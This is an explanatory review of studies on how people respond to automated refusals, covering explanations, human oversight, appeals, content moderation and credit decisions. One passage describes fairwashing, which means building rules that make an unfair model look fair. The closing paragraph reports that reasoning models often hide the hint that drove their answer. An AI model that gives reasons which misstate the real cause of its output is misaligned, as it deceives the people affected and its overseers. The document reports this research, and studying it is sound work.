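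Larger studies suggest the opposite. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human decided, an algorithm decided, or a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Participants thought the algorithm less fair than the human, but human review eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but not among everyone. In Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, participants also gave judges who worked with an AI similar ratings to human judges, and rated AI judges as less fair in both their procedure and their treatment of people.

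The meta-analysis is consistent with the larger studies. The average correlation was −0.16 when the algorithm decided alone and −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, when it only assisted a human. But these averages come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. The employer's reputation, however, suffered about equally whether the algorithm decided alone or only assisted.

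Merz and colleagues' result is therefore the exception, and it rests on a small sample. If they divided the participants evenly among the six combinations, each had only about 37 people. Their suggestion about ambiguity may still be right. In the court experiments, participants knew that the human had the final say, so they knew whom to hold responsible. If Ms Doyle were told "Our team and our AI assessed your application together", she would not know whether a person or the AI had made the final decision.

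### Oversight, explanations and appeals in one experiment

To compare the effects of a human, an explanation and an appeal, researchers need to vary all three in the same experiment. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did this at Delft University of Technology with a case much like Ms Doyle's. Their 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim, who wanted to buy a house or go on holiday. The researchers independently varied three features of the process:

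- **Explanation:** participants saw only a list of the information Kim had given the bank, or they also saw how much each item had counted and what would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight:** the system was fully automatic, or a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm was not confident.
- **Appeal:** Kim had no right to contest the refusal, could object and send new information to the same decider, or could ask a different person for a completely new decision.

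Explanations improved informational fairness and accounted for 22% of the variation in it that the other features did not explain. Appeals improved procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the variation in it, by the same measure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as probable if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The size of the stakes did not change any of these effects. The researchers did not measure acceptance.

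In the court experiments, a person decided after seeing the algorithm's advice, whereas at Kim's bank the algorithm decided and an employee stepped in only when its output was uncertain. This difference may explain why Kim's result for oversight seems to contradict theirs. Wang, Harper and Zhu, who studied the online workers' qualification, also found no benefit when a human supervised the algorithm's decisions. Human involvement may improve people's view of a decision only when the human makes it. If so, having an employee check one refusal in twenty probably won't make applicants think much better of the other nineteen.

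Oversight may even make the process seem worse. Participants thought it slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when an employee was involved, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. In their comments, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, while 47 liked the speed of automation and 39 thought it helped remove human prejudice. Research on who decides found the same mixed feelings.

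A later Delft study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), examined what a human adds. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then showed 223 people a scenario in which a municipality looks for illegal holiday rentals. They varied whether the algorithm worked alone or with a human, whether it used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public.

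Participants thought the human and algorithm together were more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone. An additional analysis suggested that they also thought the pair had more integrity, meaning that it was more honest and principled. Perceived ability and integrity, but apparently not benevolence, explained the effect on how fair the process seemed. In Merz and colleagues' experiment, benevolence explained most of the effect. The difference could reflect the task, since catching illegal landlords calls for competence more than kindness. This study, too, measured perceived fairness rather than acceptance.

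If ability and integrity are what count, the human must plausibly be able to change the decision. Yurrita and colleagues define human intervention as input from someone with the competence and authority to change the decision. The court experiments are less reassuring because even minimal scrutiny closed the gap, so human-washing with a nominal check could work.

### How much an appeal adds

The right to appeal looks like the most valuable of the features varied in the first Delft experiment. Participants' overall judgment of fairness depended mainly on how fair they found the procedure. Each extra point of procedural fairness went with about 0.87 points more overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. Explanations did little to make the procedure seem fairer, though they did make it seem more consistent, probably because they showed that the bank applies the same criteria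 to everyone.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of an appeal, because participants were partly confirming what they had read. Procedural fairness was the average of seven questions, one of which asked whether decisions could be corrected. A process with an appeal will naturally score higher on that question, and the appeal accounted for 46% of the remaining variation in the answers to it, far more than for the other questions. Explanations had a similar advantage, because informational fairness included a question about whether Kim had received thorough information.

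The version without an appeal was also harsher than most real refusals. Participants read that Kim could not contest a refusal because of time constraints. Most refusal letters don't mention appeals, which is less provoking than explicitly ruling them out. A bank whose letters don't mention appeals may therefore gain less from adding one than the experiment suggests.

Still, the appeal changed participants' answers to more than the question about correction. They also rated, from −3 to 3, how much Kim could express views and influence the outcome.

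| | Chance to express views | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objection to the same decider | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by a different person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants rated Kim's chance to be heard about a point higher when there was an appeal, but every average stayed below zero, meaning they mostly thought Kim had little say. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, Kim had little process control before the refusal, and a chance to object afterwards added only some.

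In the main experiment, an appeal raised procedural fairness about equally with and without an explanation. The data were about thirteen times as probable if appeals and explanations did not reinforce each other. But participants were judging whether Kim had a right to appeal, and none of them had to write an appeal. In a preliminary survey of 58 people, 28 said they would challenge the factors behind a decision or how much each one counted, which they could not do without knowing the factors. Someone contesting a refusal might therefore value the right to appeal much less if the letter contained nothing they could dispute.

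### Being heard before the decision

A hearing lets people speak before the decision is made. "A day in court" traditionally implies that a human listens, and in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues tested whether laypeople think an AI judge can be as fair. In two experiments, people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. Letting the parties speak to the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. In some circumstances, people thought a hearing before an AI judge was no less fair than one before a human.

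The experiments measured perceived procedural fairness, not whether the losing party would accept the ruling. They suggest that people value the chance to speak even when no human is listening, which fits Thibaut and Walker's account better than Lind and Tyler's. If people value speaking mainly as a sign of their standing in a group, as Lind and Tyler argue, it is not obvious what they would gain from speaking to a machine that belongs to no group. However, the institution using the machine might convey respect by choosing to offer a hearing.

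The bank could give Ms Doyle a hearing without a meeting. Before deciding, its program could show her the information it holds about her and let her add anything missing, such as her second job. This would cost less than an appeal to an employee, but it would help only if the program used what she added.

### What makes an appeal seem fair

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of an appeal matters as well as its existence. They cite older research by Leventhal, according to which people consider an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. The Delft experiment only partly supports this. Overall procedural fairness scores were about the same whether Kim objected to the same decider or got a new decision from a different person. The exception was the question about ethical standards, on which review by a different person scored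 0.81 points higher. Involving an employee in the original refusal did not make up for having none in the review.

Control over the result may also help. Lyons and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which an algorithm divided things among the members of a group. People thought the outcome was fairer when they could correct or appeal it. This finding concerns distributive fairness (whether the outcome is fair), whereas Kim's appeal affected procedural fairness (whether the process is fair). Group members can also renegotiate among themselves, while Ms Doyle can only ask the bank to reconsider.

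Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for appealing an algorithmic decision and found that none made the decision seem fairer, as Yurrita and colleagues note. Lyons and colleagues describe research in which people who had tried to challenge social media platforms' decisions about their posts complained that the instructions were unclear, that they got no reply and that they couldn't reach a human. Other research that Lyons and colleagues cite found that people think procedures are less fair when they take a lot of time or money. Participants in an experiment don't encounter these problems when they only read one sentence saying that Kim may appeal.

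## What people do after an automated refusal

Most of the experiments on letters, decision-makers and appeals end with a questionnaire. Companies and online platforms can see what people do after a real refusal, including whether they contact customer support, try again, leave, or break the same rule again.

### One sentence added to a payment refusal

In *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (current version 2022), the marketing researcher Geoffrey Tomaino and three colleagues tested a purpose explanation on customers of an online shopping platform. The platform's algorithm checked whether buyers had enough money in their accounts, but let some who didn't go ahead if their past purchases suggested they would soon top up. The study covered 16,399 declined purchases, worth about $164 on average. For every seventh one, or about 2,340 in all, the researchers added the sentence about protecting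 customers' financial well-being to the standard message.

According to INSEAD Knowledge, customers who got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact customer support, and support staff closed their inquiries nearly two hours sooner. They completed their purchases at least as often as other customers, so the drop in contacts probably doesn't mean more people gave up.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers counted contacts, which they do not explain in their summary. They report that every customer who got the standard message contacted support. That is surprising, because some customers would surely just buy elsewhere. Perhaps customers could release a blocked payment only through support, so contacting support was a step in the purchase rather than a complaint. Or perhaps the platform kept its real contact rate confidential, and the researchers set the rate for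 the standard message at 100 and expressed the other rate as a share of it. If the real rate for the standard message was 100%, the sentence prevented about 170 contacts among the 2,340 customers. If it was 20%, the sentence prevented about 35. An announcement of a talk on *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* describes the outcome as the volume of customer service calls, which would also fall if the same people called less often.

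The standard message gave an empty reason, "customer-related issues", so the trial measures only what stating a purpose adds beyond that. Because empty reasons can have some effect themselves, the measured effect of stating a purpose might have been larger if the comparison had been with giving no reason at all.

The extra sentence may also have given customers a rough idea of why the platform had refused them. "Customer-related issues" is vague, but "financial well-being" suggests money, so a customer who knew her balance was low could guess the problem and top up without asking anyone. If so, the sentence reduced contacts by helping customers work out the reason, rather than by persuading them that the platform's aim was respectable.

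The sentence changed who made contact, and this may also explain why inquiries became shorter. If the people with the most complicated problems no longer wrote in, the average inquiry would become shorter even if nobody felt calmer. INSEAD Knowledge instead attributes the shorter inquiries to calmer customers.

### Second chances and unfair reasons

Tomaino and colleagues followed the field experiment with three online ones. In the first, participants failed a test of visual perception. Some learned at once where they had gone wrong, some learned only the purpose of the test, and some got no explanation. When participants could retake the test, those who knew their mistake were more likely to do so and were more satisfied than the rest. When they could not retake it, those who knew the purpose were as satisfied as those who knew their mistake, and both groups were more satisfied than those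 who got no explanation.

This result helps explain when a purpose letter might be enough. Ms Doyle can apply again, so a letter about protecting customers from debt leaves out information she could use. A customer who can never reverse the decision loses less by not knowing how the company reached it.

In the next experiment, participants finished the test and then got a surprise set of extra questions. One group got no reason for the extra work, another read that it served the researchers' scientific aims, and a third read that the researchers had singled out certain participants to get more work out of them without paying more. The scientific reason satisfied people most, but even the exploitative one satisfied them more than no reason. Some participants may have given the researchers credit for being frank, or people may suspect something worse when a burden is unexplained. The experiment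 measured satisfaction with a few minutes of unpaid work, and people might react very differently to an insulting reason for losing a loan.

In the last experiment, all participants learned the purpose of the extra questions. Adding a plain account of how the algorithm had selected people made no difference to how fair or satisfying the explanation seemed. Adding that "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained" had selected them made it seem worse. On these measures, a company with an opaque system therefore does better if it gives a purpose and doesn't mention the opacity. Tomaino and colleagues recognise the danger in this, since an algorithm can pursue a fair goal by unfair means, and they suggest that regulators teach consumers the difference between fair goals and fair means.

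### Grades below what students expected

In *How Much Information?* (2016), the communication researcher René Kizilcec describes a large university class where students were upset that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They were reassured when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but became upset again when he published the original and corrected grades side by side.

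Kizilcec tested this pattern in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm combined the grades and corrected them for harsh or careless graders. Of the 120 students who took part, he analysed the 103 who had also graded their own essay and handed it in on time. He randomly assigned each of them one of three messages. The shortest gave the result as "the grade you received from your peers", although the algorithm had adjusted it. The medium message described the adjustment and its purpose. The longest also listed each peer's grade and how the algorithm had changed it.

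Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below their own estimate.

| Message | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
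| Grade and method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, method and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system 1.16 points less than the others. The gap disappeared when students received an explanation of the method, but returned when they were shown the individual grades. This fits the idea that explanations matter most after bad news. The messages arrived with the grade, unlike the screens in the garden-plot experiment.

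The sample is too small for much confidence in the details. Kizilcec's statistics imply that about half of the students in the shortest and longest conditions were disappointed. If the same was true of the medium condition, each figure in the table is an average over 15 to 20 people. Among disappointed students, the gain of 0.70 points from the shortest message to the medium one is then about 1.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this small), and researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 or more. The fall of 0.95 points from the medium message to the longest has a ratio of about 2.3, so the evidence that too much information does harm is stronger than the evidence that some information helps.

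The gap also closed partly because students who got roughly the grade they expected reported less trust with the medium message than with the shortest. The difference was 0.48 points, about 1.7 times its standard error. Kizilcec concludes that the messages made no difference to these students, but his data support their loss of trust nearly as strongly as the gain among disappointed students. A larger experiment might confirm both effects or neither.

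The harm done by showing individual grades is also odd, because facts about the particular case helped most in Henning and Langenbach's letters. Kizilcec suggests that the grades confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The grades also gave students something to dispute, since a student could now see that a classmate had given her full marks and that the algorithm had lowered them. The study can't show whether anyone acted on such a grievance, because Kizilcec measured only attitudes and did not record complaints or departures from the course.

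### The exam grades of 2020

Something similar happened to schoolchildren across England in 2020, when the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to estimate the spread of grades each school should get. The model relied mainly on the school's earlier results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in previous exams. The grades then went to students in rank order, although for very small classes the model relied on the teachers' predictions.

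If the model predicted two A grades among a school's twenty chemistry students, the student her teachers ranked third would get a B, even if they had predicted an A for her.

Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual published its method on the day of the results, in a technical report of more than 300 pages. Students protested anyway, particularly because the method limited the grades of strong students at schools with weak records. Within a week the government let students have the grades their teachers had predicted wherever these were higher.

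Several things besides the explanation could account for the anger, since this was not an experiment. University places depended on the grades, and hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, so they could easily organise. They also had a better result to compare with, which Folger's theory of imagined alternatives predicts would cause resentment. Students had little chance to contest a grade themselves, because appeals went through their schools and mostly concerned errors in data or procedure.

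A shorter and clearer report might not have helped. A letter that accurately explained the chemistry student's grade would tell her that she got a B because two classmates ranked above her and her school seldom gets more than two As. She would understand this reason, but it is exactly what she objects to. The experiments with refusal letters mostly gave reasons that readers would find relevant, such as a lack of places or too few credit points. When people consider the true reason illegitimate, a better explanation may make them angrier, and protest is a sensible response.

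### Removed posts on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of discussion communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Many moderators use programs that remove posts automatically. Having a post removed is much less serious than being refused a loan, but removals happen constantly, and the site records what people do next.

About a fifth of all posts on Reddit get removed. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to consider posting again. But only 18% of all respondents accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it.

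In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied users' behaviour by analysing 32 million posts. Explanations were associated with lower odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

These findings are observational, since moderators rather than researchers decided who got an explanation. A moderator may write a friendly note to a newcomer who forgot a question mark and delete an insult without comment. The newcomer would probably have behaved better afterwards than the person who posted the insult, even without the note. Researchers can adjust statistically for recorded differences, such as how often somebody posts, but not for a moderator's private judgment of who deserves an explanation.

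Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) uses the delay before moderators act. Someone who breaks a rule in the debating community ChangeMyView may write more comments before moderators remove the offending one. Comparing those comments with the ones they write after the removal helps to separate its effect from the effect of whatever led them to break the rule. Rule-breaking fell after removals, and it fell more in other discussions than in the one where the removed comment appeared. However, people may also cool down over time, and the comparison does not separate removals that came with a reason from those that did not.

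*Balancing Acts* compares removals with and without a reason. According to the Warrington College of Business, where one author works, the study covered about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote posts that others liked better. Both changes were larger when moderators had given an explanation or pointed to the guidelines. Here too, the difference may partly reflect which users moderators choose to write to.

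Removal explanations on Reddit are often public, so people other than the removed post's author can learn from them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, matched users who had commented in a discussion containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted more than their matches, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. The researchers could not see what users had read, so they assumed anyone who commented in a discussion had seen its explanation.

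#### Leaving as a response to refusal

A fall in rule-breaking can mislead in another way, because a user who stops posting breaks no rules. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, therefore separated three responses in 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. They estimated the probability that a user had withdrawn, shown by an unusually steep fall in posting, and the probability that she was resisting, shown by an unusually high rate of further removals. Compliance is what remains:

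P(compliance) = (1 − P(withdrawal)) × (1 − P(resistance))

If a user has a 30% chance of having withdrawn, and a 10% chance of resisting if she hasn't, her chance of complying is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

Users complied most and withdrew least after a message from a bot. They withdrew most after a message from an account representing the whole moderation team. Zhou and colleagues think the impersonal team account puts people off. Merz and colleagues similarly reported that people were uncomfortable when they could not tell who had decided. But bots may also get the easy cases, and the researchers identified bots only by names containing "bot" or "auto".

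Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. A paragraph about formatting can teach something to a person who used the wrong title format, but a person who posted a threat probably already knew the rule. This pattern is tentative because the researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

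#### Experiments by the platforms

Platforms can establish cause by assigning treatment at random. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) did this with 97,616 Reddit users in 33 communities. For a randomly chosen group, the site checked posts against the community's rules as users wrote them. If a title lacked a required question mark, for instance, the site displayed a message and could block the post until the user added one.

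People in this group submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number still up after 72 hours was 5.8% higher. Each submitted post was therefore about 1.22 times as likely to stay up that long (1.058 ÷ 0.87). Automatic removals fell by 35%. The feature did not make people more active in the community. They visited on slightly fewer days, though this difference could be due to chance.

The message on the screen is a refusal with a counterfactual explanation, and it appears while the person posting can still change the post. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block, since some rule-breaking posts never appeared simply because the site stopped them. It does suggest that people readily follow a specific instruction when doing so takes a few seconds. Ms Doyle's bank could similarly let people enter their income before they apply, but an applicant who learns that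 she needs £15,000 more a year can't raise her income that quickly.

Facebook's software scored comments for rule violations and, depending on the score, either removed a comment and notified the commenter or hid it without telling them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that commenters were less likely to post similar comments after a removal, but that hiding comments had no significant effect. Because removal and notice came together, the comparison does not show how much the notice contributed, let alone the reason in it.

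Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomised trials of quiet filtering, each with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. In the later trial, members in the test group saw 95% fewer offensive posts. They still visited, read and wrote as much as before, and were just as likely to write something offensive. Both trials changed which of other people's posts members saw, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react when a platform hides their own posts.

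### Acting on a score

Besides giving reasons, a lender could tell people how its program scored them. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested whether this changes the behaviour that the score is meant to predict. In their experiment, people played a lending game for real money. An investor has 10 units, each worth ten cents, and either keeps them or hands them to a borrower. If she hands them over, they triple to 30, and the borrower may return any amount. She gains only if he returns more than 10.

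The 566 participants all played borrowers. They first answered questions about themselves, and in some versions a machine-learning model used the answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. Before learning their own prediction, participants decided what they would repay under each one. This table shows the average repayments:

| | Predicted to repay more than 10 | Predicted to repay 10 or less |
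|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 | 12.15 |
| Only the borrower knows the prediction | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| The investor knows it too | 13.45 | 9.13 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction, and an unfavourable prediction lowered them more than a favourable one raised them. When both the investor and the borrower knew of an unfavourable prediction, the average borrower returned less than the investor had put in.

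Bauer and Gill propose two reasons. First, a score may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people judge what others expect of them. When only the borrowers knew of an unfavourable prediction, they thought the investor expected 9.14 units, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. Second, an investor who knows of the bad score and lends anyway gives the borrower an excuse, because the borrower can assume the investor didn't expect much. Borrowers in this situation thought the investor expected only 5.79 units. The self-fulfilling effect did not appear when the prediction came from human experts and the investor overrode it.

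The change came mainly from people for whom the model's prediction was wrong. Participants whose survey answers suggested that they usually return favours cut their repayments from 13.73 to 9.49 after a wrong, unfavourable prediction that the investor also knew about. Those who seemed less inclined to return favours raised theirs from 9.41 to 12.46 after a wrong, favourable one. Accurate predictions made no significant difference. The survey answers are a rough guide, though, because they correctly classified only 63% of the borrowers who played without a prediction. Participants also made decisions under both predictions, one after the other, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

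None of these borrowers was refused, since each decided how much to repay if the investor lent. They resemble applicants who get a loan despite a poor score and learn the score afterwards. If a bank told such customers their scores and then used their repayments to check its program, the program's predictions could prove accurate partly because the customers had believed them.

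## When an explanation wins acceptance of a wrong decision

The shopping platform's customers contacted support less often after reading one extra sentence. That is a success only if the refusals were correct, though a company would naturally count it as one regardless. If Ms Doyle's bank was right to refuse her, accepting the letter saves her an evening on a hopeless appeal. But if the bank overlooked her second job, she loses a loan she should have had by accepting the letter, and the bank never learns of its mistake. In most experiments on refusals, researchers can't tell these cases apart because they never establish whether the decision was right. To compare the cases, they have to include wrong refusals on purpose.

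### Five credit card applications

Staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, ran such an experiment with two academics. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 British adults five credit card applications in random order. For each one, participants imagined being the applicant and read a profile, which they were to treat as true, followed by a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They knew that an algorithm had helped the lender decide and could make mistakes. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and they earned money for every correct judgement.

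The lender was right to approve one application and right to refuse another. The other three refusals were wrong:

| Error | The applicant | Why the algorithm counted against her |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Had no debt collection accounts | The lender's records showed one |
| Too much weight on one fact | Earned £180,000 and used 11% of her credit limit | She had one debt collection account |
| Relevant facts ignored | Earned £280,000 | She had a late payment, had paid off only 2% of her credit and used 80% of her limit |

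The researchers randomly assigned each participant one kind of explanation for all five applications. The simplest listed six facts that the lender held, such as income and late payments, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It did not show which facts the algorithm had used. The second kind showed only those facts, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third added averages and sources to the second, and the fourth also gave the algorithm's rule. For the applicant with £180,000, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the last 24 months, meaning one or more.

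In the terms used for Ms Doyle's letters, the list resembles a general rule, and the other three are increasingly complete causal explanations. The next table is derived from the regression results in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025).

| | List of data | Facts used | Facts used, averages and sources | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
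| Did not challenge: wrong data | 8% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Did not challenge: too much weight on one fact | 23% | 29% | 29% | 41% |
| Did not challenge: relevant facts ignored | 49% | 60% | 63% | 69% |

The last three rows slightly overstate acceptance because they include people who answered "I don't know" and the few who dropped out, but the pattern is still clear. The fuller explanations did not increase acceptance of the correct refusal, which nearly everyone accepted, but they led many more people to accept two of the wrong ones.

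A lender could easily mistake this for an improvement. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly because its algorithm ignores relevant facts, and everyone who doesn't accept a correct refusal challenges it. With the list of data, the lender would receive 54 challenges from the 900 people it was right to refuse and 51 from the 100 it was wrong to refuse. With the fullest explanation, it would still receive 54 from the first group but only 31 from the second. Total challenges would fall by about a fifth, from 105 to 85, entirely because fewer people with a good case would challenge the decision.

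A challenge also has to give the right grounds. In the experiment, the lender's message warned that it would reconsider only for a "valid, appropriate reason". Participants who challenged a decision therefore chose a reason from a list. When the algorithm had ignored relevant facts, 61% of the challengers who had seen the list of data chose that reason, compared with 44% of those who had seen the rule. Multiplying by the share who challenged at all gives the share of participants who both objected and knew why:

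- With the list of data: 0.51 × 0.61 = 31%
- With the rule: 0.31 × 0.44 = 14%

Challengers found the other error of judgement, relying too much on one fact, harder to identify. When the algorithm had made this error, about four in five challengers complained instead that it had ignored relevant facts. A sensible reviewer would probably accept either complaint, because the two are so similar.

### The error that explanations helped people find

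The results for wrong data were the opposite. This was the only error participants could check directly, by comparing the lender's message with the profile. More than nine in ten spotted it whichever explanation they saw, but the rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among those who saw only the facts the algorithm had used, with or without averages and sources, than among those who saw the list. This advantage disappeared when the researchers added the rule.

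Fuller explanations also helped people identify what had gone wrong. Among participants who challenged the decision, 69% of those with the list said the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 78% to 80% of the others.

A causal letter can show Ms Doyle that the bank overlooked her second job, but it helps her much less if the bank has her income right and gives it too much weight. To object to that weight, she needs her own view of how a bank should judge applicants, and a confident statement of how this bank judges them may discourage her from forming one.

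### Two hypotheses

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. The first is that people notice an error more easily when they have less to read. In the case with the wrong data, the list had six rows, while the explanations limited to the facts used had only one, the row with the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whom they cite, also found that more information made a model's mistakes harder to detect. If so, the advantage could reverse for an algorithm that uses dozens of facts, since an explanation would have to cover all of them.

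But the amount of reading can't explain the results for the applicant who earned £180,000. For that applicant too, participants who saw only the facts used had one row to read, and they did worse than participants who had six rows.

The second hypothesis is that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic and stop asking whether the logic is any good. An applicant with one debt collection account reads that the lender rejects anyone with at least one. The rule fits her case, so the decision seems correct. This would explain why adding the rule did the most harm where the rule was at fault, raising the share who failed to challenge from 29% to 41%. The researchers call both hypotheses speculative because they did not design the experiment to test them.

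Participants may also have understood the task differently once they saw the rule. They earned money for judging whether a decision was correct, and after reading the lender's rule they might reasonably have taken "correct" to mean "in line with the rule". If so, they were answering a different question rather than being misled. A real applicant might interpret the decision the same way, but she has a stronger motive to ask whether the rule is sensible.

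Knowing more about the algorithm did not help people notice its errors of judgement. When asked which change to a profile would most help an application, 83% to 86% of participants without the list chose correctly, compared with 67% of those with it, yet those without the list missed more errors. The rule also left people more confused about who decides. The lender's message explained that the algorithm only flags risky applications for staff to review, but only 34% of participants given the rule understood this, compared with 46% of those given the list. This may be because the rule ended with an instruction to reject the application.

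### More confident and less accurate

Among participants who saw the list, 62% thought they had enough information about how the lender had decided, compared with 78% of those who saw the rule. The share who felt confident about disagreeing with the algorithm rose from 72% to between 76% and 78% with the three fuller explanations. A lender that surveyed its customers would conclude that the rule was the best of the four explanations, although it produced the worst judgements.

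Belton and colleagues see a possible gap here between how well people think they can judge decisions and how well they do. But participants were asked only how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone can be ready to object to mistakes but bad at noticing them, so the answers don't show that participants overrated their ability to find errors. Still, a survey on confidence alone would not have revealed the problem.

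### How far the result reaches

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, because the researchers thought it uninformative to have people judge a decision they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore can't show that the fuller explanations were worse than none. The list may instead have been unusually helpful. It showed the applicant's income of £280,000 beside the average of £43,166, which makes a refusal look odd. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm had not used it. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but only the people given the list saw it again next to the lender's decision.

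The effect of the rule does not have this weakness. The third and fourth explanations were identical except for the rule, and adding it reduced correct challenges to all three wrong refusals, by 2, 12 and 5 percentage points. This is the experiment's best evidence that an accurate explanation can make people worse at finding mistakes.

The study's definition of a mistake is open to some dispute. The researchers built a simple algorithm from the FCA's credit records to predict who would miss a payment within a year, and constructed cases that such an algorithm would probably get wrong. Because the applicants were not real, no actual repayment could show that a refusal was a mistake. A cautious lender might well refuse somebody who has paid off 2% of her credit and missed a payment, whatever she earns. About half of the participants with the list did not challenge that refusal.

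The correct refusal, by contrast, was an obvious one, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts, earned about £21,000 and was using 96% of her credit limit. With the simplest explanation, 94% of people accepted it, which left almost no room for a better explanation to raise acceptance. If the refusal had been correct but surprising, a causal explanation might have raised acceptance considerably, as it raised ratings of fairness in the experiments with letters. So the finding that explanations had no benefit for correct refusals rests on a single case and is weaker than the finding that they did harm.

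Finally, participants had no reason to want the credit card. They gained by being accurate, whereas a refused applicant gains whenever her challenge succeeds, even if the refusal was correct. Real applicants would presumably challenge more refusals, both correct and wrong. The experiment can't show whether their suspicion would cancel the effect of the rule or leave it intact.

### Explanations that misstate the cause

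All the explanations in the FCA experiment described the algorithm accurately. Rudin objected to using simpler models to imitate opaque ones because their explanations may misdescribe how the opaque model works. An institution could also exploit this deliberately by looking for the most respectable explanation that fits its decisions.

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed how an explanation can make an unfair model look fairer. Their program searches many short lists of if-then rules for one that reproduces most of the model's decisions but appears fairer than the model is. They found such lists when they tested the program on data about Americans' incomes and reoffending. The program can also do this for a single person, by looking for fairer-looking rules that lead to the decision she received.

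An invented example shows why a close match is little protection. A bank refuses 40 of 100 applicants from the north of a city and 20 of 100 from the south, partly because its model uses their addresses. Somebody then finds a rule based only on income that would refuse 32 from the north and 28 from the south.

| | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the bank's model | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
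| Refused under the income rule | 32 | 28 | 4 points |

If the rule matches the bank's decisions as closely as possible, it differs on only 8 people in each half of the city, or 16 of 200. It then reproduces 92% of the decisions while hiding most of the difference between north and south. A refused applicant from the north could check her income against the rule and find that her refusal is consistent with it. To notice the unequal treatment, she would need to know that southerners with the same income got loans, but she doesn't see their letters.

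If Belton and colleagues' second hypothesis is right, this kind of explanation is particularly dangerous. People who check only whether a decision followed the stated rule will be satisfied by any rule chosen to fit the decision.

Language models raise the same problem without anybody intending to deceive. A model can give a fluent reason for its answer that doesn't describe what led to the answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%.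 Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method works on any model.

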